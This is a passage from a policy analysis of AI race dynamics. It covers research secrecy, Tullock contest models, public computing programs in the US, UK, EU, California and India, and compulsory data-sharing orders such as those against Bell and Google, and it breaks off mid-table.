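Published AI research as a whole has become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, while the number of papers grew tenfold.

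The share of AI papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14 percent since 2020, although other researchers engage with these papers more. Companies may be publishing on their own websites instead.

Since 2018, industry conference papers have documented their methods more thoroughly than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, companies could be growing more secretive about their most valuable findings even as their published papers become more open.

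AI companies still share some information about risks. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on how people misuse its models, partly so that other developers can recognize similar threats (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026, *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*).

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Bostrom noted in 2017. According to an August 2025 Fortune headline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his employees were refusing $100 million payouts from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. A company offering that much is probably paying for what recruits know as well as for their talent. Secrecy can itself encourage researchers to leave. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that publishing restrictions were the direct reason some researchers left DeepMind.

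The largest remaining channel may be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes releases by the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and finds that the performance gap between open and closed models has shrunk. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed but have also released open ones, Gemma and gpt-oss. The 2026 AI Index reports that uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. But small variations on old models count the same in that figure as new models near the frontier.

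Other changes point toward secrecy. Mistral did not openly release the weights of Medium 3, the flagship model that Wan and colleagues scored. Open models also come with less information than before. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A rival that downloads a model without this information can use it, modify it and study its answers, but still has to work out how to build the next one.

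### Who gains from a more decisive race

The two-player Tullock contest shows which companies would want secrecy if its only effect were to raise decisiveness. In Sahm's setup, while both sides choose fixed efforts and with p again standing for the stronger side's chance of winning, the payoffs are

Stronger side: p(1 − r(1 − p))

Weaker side: ω(1 − p)(1 − rp)

| Decisiveness (r) | Stronger, ω = 0.9 | Weaker, ω = 0.9 | Stronger, ω = 0.5 | Weaker, ω = 0.5 | Stronger, ω = 0.1 | Weaker, ω = 0.1 |
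|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| 2 or more | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The weaker side does best in a lottery, while a clear leader does best in an all-pay auction. If ω is below about 0.37, every increase in decisiveness (r) up to 2 raises the stronger side's payoff. If ω is 0.5, the stronger side does equally well in a lottery and an all-pay auction, and worst when r is about 1.16, so it might resist a small increase in decisiveness but welcome a large one.

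Close rivals could both gain from a pact to share research. With ω = 0.9, a pact that cut r from 1 to 0.5 would raise the stronger side's payoff by about 40 percent and the weaker side's by about 60 percent. But each would gain more by receiving the other's findings while withholding its own, and neither can easily check what the other withholds.

Secrecy can also widen the gap between rivals, which may matter more to a leader than decisiveness does. A rival that has to rediscover a method needs more resources to make the same progress, which lowers ω. Suppose r is 1 and ω is 0.5. Switching to an all-pay auction would raise the leader's payoff from 0.44 to 0.50, while lowering ω to 0.4 and keeping r at 1 would raise it to 0.51.

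Companies' behavior fits these incentives only loosely. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all kept the flagship models in the 2025 index closed, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, IBM and AI21 Labs released theirs with open weights. This matches the prediction of Mladenovic and colleagues that developers who are behind have the most to gain from opening their models. But Amazon, Mistral and Writer also kept theirs closed, and few people would call them leaders. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points on the index, so a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it built the model.

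### Secrecy about methods and secrecy about capabilities

A company that hides its methods reduces what rivals can learn from it. If it hides how capable its models are, rivals can learn just as much about how to build their own, but they may misjudge how far ahead or behind they are. The two kinds of secrecy can therefore affect a race differently, and companies currently hide their methods much more than their capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish test results for their flagship models, though often without enough detail for anyone else to reproduce them. Customers want to know what a model can do before they pay for it, so companies have a commercial reason to disclose its capabilities, at least once it is on sale.

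In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. Companies that hide their methods but advertise their results could be moving toward the more dangerous combination of high decisiveness and publicly known capabilities. However, the level of decisiveness at which the effect reverses depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation.

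Companies also disclose their capabilities selectively. DeepMind's managers reportedly blocked comparisons in which Gemini did badly, so outsiders may think its models are stronger than they are. In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it to publish such reports on a fixed timetable and name the outside testers, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). One of them, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned that a dangerous race could follow if leading companies treated these commitments as optional. Google could meet these demands without revealing how it trains its models, so meeting them would do little to reduce decisiveness.

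### Reasons for keeping research private

Companies have defensible reasons for secrecy. A model that finds software vulnerabilities quickly can help criminals as well as defenders, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos to its own disadvantage. A company that has spent heavily on research can also legitimately protect its commercial interests. The safety argument is weaker when the withheld information is merely embarrassing, as with the unfavorable comparisons at DeepMind. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites some observers who noted that AI companies became secretive just as their models became economically useful. Keeping a method private has the same effect on decisiveness whatever the motive.

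Bostrom thought the right amount of openness might change over time. Research published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness could bring benefits without making the final race closer. A developer could start open and close later. OpenAI's history roughly follows this path, whether or not the company planned it. But Bostrom also pointed out that a developer who keeps the option of closing can't use openness to make a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise could make a race less intense, because developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety.

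He also saw two advantages of openness that the contest models leave out. Outside researchers can find safety problems that a lab's own staff overlook, since people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its performance. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI. On balance, he still judged that openness about science and code could increase the risk of catastrophe by making the final race closer.

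Later writers have disagreed about when to stop releasing AI models openly. According to Mladenovic and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models are the right choice in the early and middle stages of the technology, while Seger and colleagues considered other ways of sharing in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

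### Whether secrecy has changed the speed of the race

The evidence that leading companies have become more secretive about their methods is strong, because it comes from their own documents, from employees and from outside researchers who counted disclosures. But it doesn't show that secrecy has made them race harder. Even if secrecy did raise decisiveness, total effort in the Tullock model could fall when one company is far enough ahead.

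The causation could also run the other way. OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4, and DeepMind's scientists gave a similar explanation for their employer's rules. A fiercer race would make companies both faster and more secretive, so the two would rise together even if secrecy had no effect on speed.

It is also uncertain whether less publication has left rivals with less knowledge. The shrinking gap between open and closed models suggests that followers can still keep up, perhaps by making the same discoveries, hiring people who know the methods or training on a leader's outputs. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would hold back progress elsewhere. ITdaily saw no sign that the restrictions had slowed Google's own products. Both could be right, in which case secrecy would widen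 Google's lead only by slowing its rivals.

Comparing DeepMind's pace before and after its change of policy would be a weak test of how secrecy affects pace. The change began with a merger of Google's two main AI labs, only months after the launch of ChatGPT had given Google a new reason to hurry. A better test would compare labs that restricted publication at different times for reasons unrelated to competition, and would measure their pace without relying on what they chose to disclose.

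## Policy record: public computing power

A developer that learns a rival's methods still needs computing power to use them, and the leading companies have far more of it than universities or start-ups. Several governments now pay for machines that outsiders can use free or at a discount. Their stated aims are scientific discovery, economic growth and less dependence on foreign suppliers, not a slower AI race. But these programs are the closest thing to a trial of common access, so it matters how large they are and whether they reach the leading developers.

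### What governments have built and promised

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024. NSF, the science agency that leads it, counts over 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators. NAIRR mostly connects these users with computers that public laboratories, universities and companies already run. The $35 million for its new operations center pays for a portal, training and coordination over five years, so it will not buy a large new computer.

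According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own machines, with 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, and another £1 billion will help increase total capacity twentyfold by 2030. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* promised a sixfold increase there by spring 2026, but the government's guidance from June 2026 still lists only the two original systems. A further £750 million will go into a new supercomputer, the first part of which should start running in early 2028, according to the *Expression of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, the British technology ministry. The finished machine will draw 20 to 30 megawatts, compared with the 5 megawatts that Computer Weekly gives for the Bristol facility.

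The European Union has the largest plans. Its supercomputing body already oversees 19 "AI factories", which support start-ups and small firms. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much bigger "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum size as 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or 600,000 in total.

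The headline budget is €30 billion, most of it not yet committed. About €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the four smaller projects can each get €100 million from the EU in the first phase and the three larger ones €200 million, for a total of €1 billion. The second phase would add €4 billion, and member states would match both sums. Only the first €1 billion is firm, because the rest of the EU's contribution depends on its next long-term budget. A smaller site needs only as many advanced chips in the first phase as Europe's most powerful AI factory has today.

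Bids for the larger sites closed on December 3, 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for smaller sites to February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit money. Sites have up to 18 months after selection to open, so some may not open until the second half of 2028.

California's 2025 AI safety law called for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, but under the California Government Code the section on CalCompute takes effect only once the state sets money aside for it. The state left CalCompute out of its 2026 budget. An independent group then organized the planning consortium itself, with the responsible agency's approval, and expects to report by January 1, 2027, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep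 pace* (2026).

India mostly subsidizes the rent on privately owned chips. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. In 2025 the government said providers had made about 38,000 chips available to start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

| Program | Available now | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Shared public and private machines | A permanent national service |
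| UK AIRR | About 6,500 chips on two systems | Twenty times the early-2025 capacity by 2030 |
| EU | 19 AI factories | Up to seven sites with at least 600,000 chips in total |
| CalCompute | Nothing | A report by January 1, 2027 |
| IndiaAI | About 38,000 subsidized chips (2025) | Further expansion |

### Who may use the machines

NAIRR's eligibility rules largely exclude the leading AI developers. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, the call is open to US universities, nonprofits and public agencies, and to start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. GovExec (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia take part as partners who provide resources, so the program's main connection to frontier AI development is that it receives resources from companies like these.

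The British rules are slightly broader and let researchers in industry apply for a trial allocation of up to 10,000 chip-hours, enough to run about five chips for three months. The largest allocation in the *AI open access call* from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, was 1.4 million chip-hours. That is equivalent to running 160 chips continuously for a year, or about 3 percent of the Bristol machine. It is plenty for a university laboratory but far too little to challenge a leading AI company.

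The gigafactories could matter more. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), they should support the training of frontier models and favor start-ups and small and medium-sized firms as users. A European developer some way behind the leaders could gain a lot from one if the operators gave it a large enough block of computing time.

Even so, the public sums are small compared with what the companies spend. Anthropic's recent agreements for computing power, estimated at up to $517 billion, are worth around fifteen times the EU's headline figure and about 500 times the price of Britain's new supercomputer. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because $517 billion is a maximum, such contracts presumably run for years, and much of the capacity will serve customers. But a tenth of that sum would still exceed all the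 public and private money the EU hopes to raise for its seven sites.

These programs are too small to have had much effect on the race in either direction, so continued racing is not evidence that common access fails. Predicting the effect of a much larger program requires theory.

### Cheaper computing power for the weaker side

Suppose a leader pays 1 for each unit of computing power and its rival pays 4, perhaps because it has to rent machines at a high price. Relative strength, ω, is then 0.25. With r = 1 and a prize worth 1 to each, total effort is ω/(1 + ω). A public program that lowers the rival's price raises ω.

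| Rival's price | ω | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

Equal prices multiply total effort by two and a half. The rival accounts for most of the increase, but the leader also uses 56 percent more computing power because its lead no longer protects it. This is the discouragement effect in reverse. Halving the rival's price is enough to produce most of the leader's increase, raising its use of computing power by 39 percent.

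Equal access could still reduce total effort if it also made the contest much less decisive. Total effort between equal competitors is r/2, so decisiveness, r, would have to fall from 1 to below 0.4 just to bring effort under its original 0.20. A subsidy changes only the cost of effort, so there is no reason to expect it to lower r that far.

Public machines can also bring in new contestants. Suppose two developers each pay 1 per unit of effort and use 0.25 units. A newcomer's first bit of effort raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/0.5, or 2, so it enters only if a unit costs it less than 2. If a public program halves the newcomer's price from 3 to 1.5, it enters and total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The two original developers barely react, each going from 0.25 to 0.245. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe would hit everyone, and each lab races harder as others join.

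### A ceiling instead of a subsidy

Computing power stops being a way to win only if no competitor can buy more of it than the others. That requires either the same limit for every competitor or a shared pool with no large private machines outside it.

In the earlier example, the leader pays 1 per unit of effort and the rival pays 4. If a ceiling limits each of them to 0.10 units, the leader, which would otherwise use more, uses the full 0.10. The rival increases its effort from 0.04 to 0.058, and its chance of winning rises from 20 to 37 percent. Total effort still falls, from 0.20 to 0.16. Like the subsidy, the ceiling makes the two more equal, but it does so by holding back the leader rather than speeding up the rival.

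A ceiling can raise total effort if the contest is very decisive. In an all-pay auction without a ceiling, the same two developers would use a combined 0.16 units on average. A government ceiling of 0.12 would let the rival match the leader's highest possible effort, which it could not do before. Both would then go to the limit and tie, raising total effort to 0.24. Only a ceiling below about 0.08 would bring total effort below its level without a ceiling.

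The pace of progress would also fall by a smaller proportion than computing power. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, and halving the share that goes to research delays the end of the takeoff period from 18 months to 22. If a ceiling instead froze each lab's total computing power at its starting level, and labs still put half of it into research, the same equations give a takeoff of about 32 months. Stopping growth therefore delays the end of takeoff more than a single large cut does, at least when computing power would otherwise double every six months. Developers under a ceiling would also still compete through better methods and staff.

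The public programs add machines but don't limit how many the leading companies can buy. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, doesn't set a limit either. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it includes no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

### The price of computing power

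A government could also make computing power dearer or cheaper for everyone. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its performance and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

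safety odds = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Doubling the computing power a developer uses for both safety and capability multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance. Doubling then raises that chance to 83 percent if θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 74 percent if θ is 2. When developers are identical, raising the price of computing power therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

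A rise in the price of computing power makes the race safer or more dangerous by changing what developers can afford, not by changing how decisive the contest is. In terms of computing power, the contest is a Tullock contest with decisiveness r equal to β, and the price does not affect β.

The findings on selective subsidies give less support to public computing programs, which direct their help at weaker developers. In one set of simulations, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price for whoever receives it. When θ is fairly high, subsidizing the stronger developer is safer than subsidizing the weaker one, because a leader under less pressure spends more on safety. When θ is higher still, subsidizing neither is safest. Helping the weaker developer can be the better policy when θ is low, because neither developer then has to give up much safety to compete.

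Very large subsidies work differently from moderate ones. If one developer gets computing power at almost no cost, its rivals can't keep up, and it can win while spending heavily on safety. The probability of a disaster then falls toward zero. This policy picks a winner, which is roughly the opposite of equal access, and a smaller subsidy to one developer can raise the risk. The result also weakens if developers value performance for its own sake, since the favored one might then use its cheap computing power to go faster.

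Subsidizing the most careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views are closer, the subsidy can do harm, because the less careful rival sacrifices safety to stay competitive. In some of the simulations, subsidizing the developer who fears a disaster less is safer, because the other won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

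Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values rather than by proving them. They also kept the number of developers fixed, so the model doesn't cover what happens when cheap computing power attracts a new developer.

### More firms, richer firms and a cautious public one

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and so raises the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives.

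Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources reduce the risk because firms put some of them into safety. Above that number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet firms race anyway, and extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by someone else would hit firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they might as well try to win.

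A broad public computing program gives each developer more resources, which helps only when there are few developers, but it also makes room for more of them. Dziuda suggests pairing support for firms with limits on how many compete, a combination that hardly any advocates of wider access have in mind.

The model is more favorable to another kind of public involvement, a government-backed developer that puts safety before speed. Such a developer could lower the overall risk, partly because private rivals would respond by becoming more cautious. Its caution could outweigh the effect of adding another competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find this benefit only in some environments, and it presumably depends on the public developer being good enough for rivals to take seriously. The developer would also have to stay cautious when politicians asked why it was behind. NAIRR, AIRR and the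 gigafactories provide computing time to other people's projects, so they are not developers of this kind.

### What public machines are good for

There is a case for public computing power even if it doesn't make AI racing less intense. Academic researchers often can't afford the machines that AI research requires, and NSF says the NAIRR pilot enabled work that might otherwise have been difficult or impossible. In Britain, the company Astronomical AI used the Bristol machine to train lung cancer diagnosis models on large sets of CT scans. These are reasonable returns on modest budgets, although the agencies mostly report how many projects they supported, so it is hard to tell what those projects would have achieved without help.

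For this debate, safety research may be the strongest use of public computing power. The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasized projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and interpretability and security remain among the program's goals. Public researchers usually publish, so their safety findings can reach every developer at once. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, but this cancels at most about a third of the benefit.

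In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed a more specific role for CalCompute, which would give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verification organizations would fund this work. The proposal would directly affect frontier developers, who would help fund tests of their own systems. If the testers saw new systems early, rivals might also learn sooner when one of them had pulled ahead, which makes a mutual slowdown easier to maintain.

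Many supporters mainly want power to be less concentrated. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, told StateScoop that safety oversight is only a small part of what communities need, and that they want some control over what private companies are doing. The EU has a similar worry about foreign suppliers, which provide more than 80 percent of its key digital products and services. Its gigafactories would reduce that dependence only partly, because the chips would still be American (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

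Dispersing power can conflict with slowing the race. A program large enough to create serious new competitors would make the industry less concentrated and, in most of these models, faster. Someone who fears a monopoly over advanced AI more than an accident could reasonably accept a faster race.

### A single international facility

A pooled international project would avoid the conflict in principle, because many countries could share control of one development program. Proposals differ on whether members could also keep their own programs. The 2025 proposal for joint infrastructure among the United States and its allies would allow it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, instead proposed a worldwide moratorium on developing advanced AI outside a single institution.

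A project would remove the incentive to race only if it were exclusive. A sole developer has no rival to beat and bears all the danger its speed creates, so in Gan's model it would choose the same pace as labs that coordinate fully. It would go slowly out of self-interest, provided its managers feared a catastrophe as much as the labs in the model do. However, a single institution would hold enormous power, and no independent competitor could expose its mistakes. It would also need a way to find large secret data centers, since one well-equipped outsider would restart the race.

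In Gan's model, a less ambitious pool would lower the probability of catastrophe if it merged two of three racing labs, but would raise that probability if it joined the same three labs as a fourth competitor.

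## Policy record: compulsory sharing and foreign rivals

Public machines don't give rivals access to the leading companies' inventions and data. Governments have sometimes gone further and ordered a dominant company to share them. They wanted more competition, so an order that achieved it could be a failure for a government that wanted a slower race. The best-documented order opened the Bell System's patents in 1956. Two recent orders require Google to share search data, and AI companies are among the possible recipients.

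### Bell's patents

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment and owned the laboratory that invented the transistor. The US government sued it for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. To settle the case, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. It found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimated that follow-on innovation rose 17 percent overall and attributed the increase mainly to young and small companies.

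Free licenses helped newcomers in other industries but did not produce a similar increase in invention in Bell's own, probably because Bell still both made telephone equipment and ran the telephone companies that bought it. A rival could use Bell's patents but would have struggled to find customers. The comparison covers only what others did with Bell's inventions, not whether Bell itself did more or less research afterward.

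The free licenses covered only existing patents. Such a rule helps others catch up without reducing what the leader gains from its next discovery, which is the worst combination for slowing a race. In the earlier logistic example with a head start of 100, sharing half the old research but none of the new would raise each lab's effort from 0.7 units to 4.2, twice the level when the labs share half of both.

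Bell's case was also easier than an AI case would be, because patents are public and other companies needed only permission to use the inventions. AI developers keep their most valuable methods secret, so a government would first have to find out what those methods are.

### Google's search data in the United States

In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. The extra users gave it more data, which it used to improve its results and attract still more users.

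These deals also discouraged rivals from investing, according to court findings cited in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone", and Microsoft had little reason to spend more on search when it had almost no chance of winning a default deal. This looks like the discouragement effect in a real industry, although the contracts also kept rivals from reaching users. A remedy that worked would reverse the effect and raise total investment in search.

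Mehta ordered Google to share data to narrow the "scale gap" between it and its rivals and the resulting gap in quality, Fortune (2025) reported. He refused to ban Google's payments for default placement or to make it sell its Chrome browser.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give competitors the address of each page in its web index, the times when Google first saw and last visited the page, and a spam score. Google must also give them the user data behind two families of its search models at least twice during the order's six years. Competitors pay the marginal cost, meaning the direct cost of supplying the additional data. Google does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models.

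To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must not pose a risk to US national security. AI companies can qualify too. Recipients may not pass on or sell the data without permission.

Google must also supply competitors with finished search results for five years, on terms at least as good as its existing customers get. In the first year, a competitor may use them for at most 40 percent of its US queries. The limit then falls, to push competitors to build their own technology. Mehta narrowed the government's original data-sharing proposal partly to protect Google's and its competitors' incentives to innovate.

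Google has appealed, arguing that complying would expose trade secrets it could not recover if it won, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused to pause the order in May 2026 because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet show concrete harm. Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026) adds that Google may ask again once a competitor is set to get access.

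The government has also appealed because it still wants a ban on Google's payments. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told Mehta the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what he ordered.

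It is therefore too early to say whether the order will change rivalry or even bring in new competitors. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the measures could succeed even if Google stays on top. Market share would be the wrong measure of racing in any case, since Google could keep its share by working harder in response to stronger rivals.

### The same kind of data in Europe

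Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has required Google to offer rival search engines anonymized data on what people search for, what results they see and what they click. This obligation doesn't depend on a court first finding a violation.

Google's first offer nominally met this duty but had almost no effect. The company released the data once a quarter, when it was 4.5 months old on average. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Small search engines need data on rare queries most, because they see too few of them to learn from. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the offer removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries, excluded AI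 chatbots, and had no meaningful uptake.

After two years of talks, the Commission issued a binding decision on July 16, 2026 that details what Google must do. Recipients get more detailed data, as little as a week old, for up to five years each. AI chatbots that offer search can apply. Applicants need 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either at least two years of operation there or, for newer companies, more than €50 million in investment.

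Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing plus a limited return on the capital required. It had wanted a price based on the data's value, but the Commission rejected this. If rivals had to pay the full value of each finding they received, the leader would earn back much of what it lost by sharing, and its incentive to stay ahead would barely weaken.

Sharing under the new terms must start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

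| Order | What the leader shares | With whom | Price | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1956 | All existing patents | Other companies | Free | More invention, but only outside telecommunications |
| Google, US, 2025 | Parts of its web index and some user data | Approved search and AI competitors | Marginal cost | None measured |
| Google, EU, 2026 | Anonymized queries, rankings, clicks and views | Eligible search engines and AI chatbots | Extra cost plus a limited return | No uptake of the earlier offer; new terms start in 2027 |

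None of these orders makes the leader hand over the methods it is currently developing. In the contest models' terms, they mostly strengthen the weaker side. The European duty comes closest to lowering decisiveness because it continues as Google gains users. Each additional search improves Google's results but also adds to its rivals' data, so a current lead brings Google a smaller advantage later. The Commission nevertheless expects Google to keep all its incentives to innovate, since its algorithms stay private and rivals get only a reduced version of its data.

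### What AI laws and agreements require

AI laws require even less sharing. None of the main American laws and proposals described here requires a developer to give capability findings to its rivals.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and comply with whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but they will have 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

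In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see a company's latest methods, but showing methods to the government is very different from sharing them with a competitor. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits would control speed directly, like the common speed limit in Gan's model, and leave the companies' research private.

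The voluntary agreements are similar. Gan notes that the White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results of their safety audits. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

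Safety reports may still show rivals how capable a model is, but they reveal little about how to build one.

The Google orders come closer to compulsory sharing between AI developers than any of these AI laws, but they cover data about searches rather than AI research. The EU also forbids recipients from training general-purpose AI models on the data. The American order does not explicitly ban this, but recipients may use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product.

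### Pooling research without an order

AI companies could share findings voluntarily, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the Act, qualifying joint ventures and standards development get a "rule of reason" assessment, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

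This approach probably favors pooling that speeds up research. Companies that shared findings to avoid duplicating work could argue that customers would get better products sooner. An agreement to share findings in order to weaken the companies' own incentive to compete would be harder to defend, because its purpose would be to reduce competition. The same pool could do both, so the outcome might depend heavily on what the companies had written about their reasons.

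The signatories of the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan reports that the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

A law requiring sharing could remove much of this uncertainty. It would still need to limit what companies discussed, since regular contact between research teams could also help the companies coordinate product launches. If the pool included only the leading companies, their shared knowledge might also protect them from smaller competitors while reducing rivalry among them.

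### Two domestic labs and a foreign one

Domestic laws also cannot bind every competitor. Suppose two domestic labs and one foreign lab are level in a logistic contest. Each domestic lab passes a fraction β of its findings to the other. A fraction λ, the leakage rate, reaches the foreign lab, which shares nothing in return.

When three labs are level, gaining one unit on one rival raises a lab's chance of winning by m/9, where m is decisiveness. A domestic lab that does an extra unit of research gains 1 − β on its domestic rival and 1 − λ on the foreign lab. Its chance therefore rises by

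m × (2 − β − λ) / 9

Without sharing or leakage, the bracketed expression is 2. Complete domestic sharing reduces it only to 1, because the domestic lab can still pull ahead of the foreign one. The foreign lab gains a full unit on both rivals whatever β and λ are, so its incentive stays at 2m/9 as long as the labs are level.

The table uses the same prize, costs and decisiveness as the earlier logistic example. All three labs can adjust their research, so small differences in position can slightly change their incentives.

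| Domestic sharing (β) | Leakage (λ) | Research per domestic lab | Foreign lab's research | Domestic labs' capability | Foreign lab's capability |
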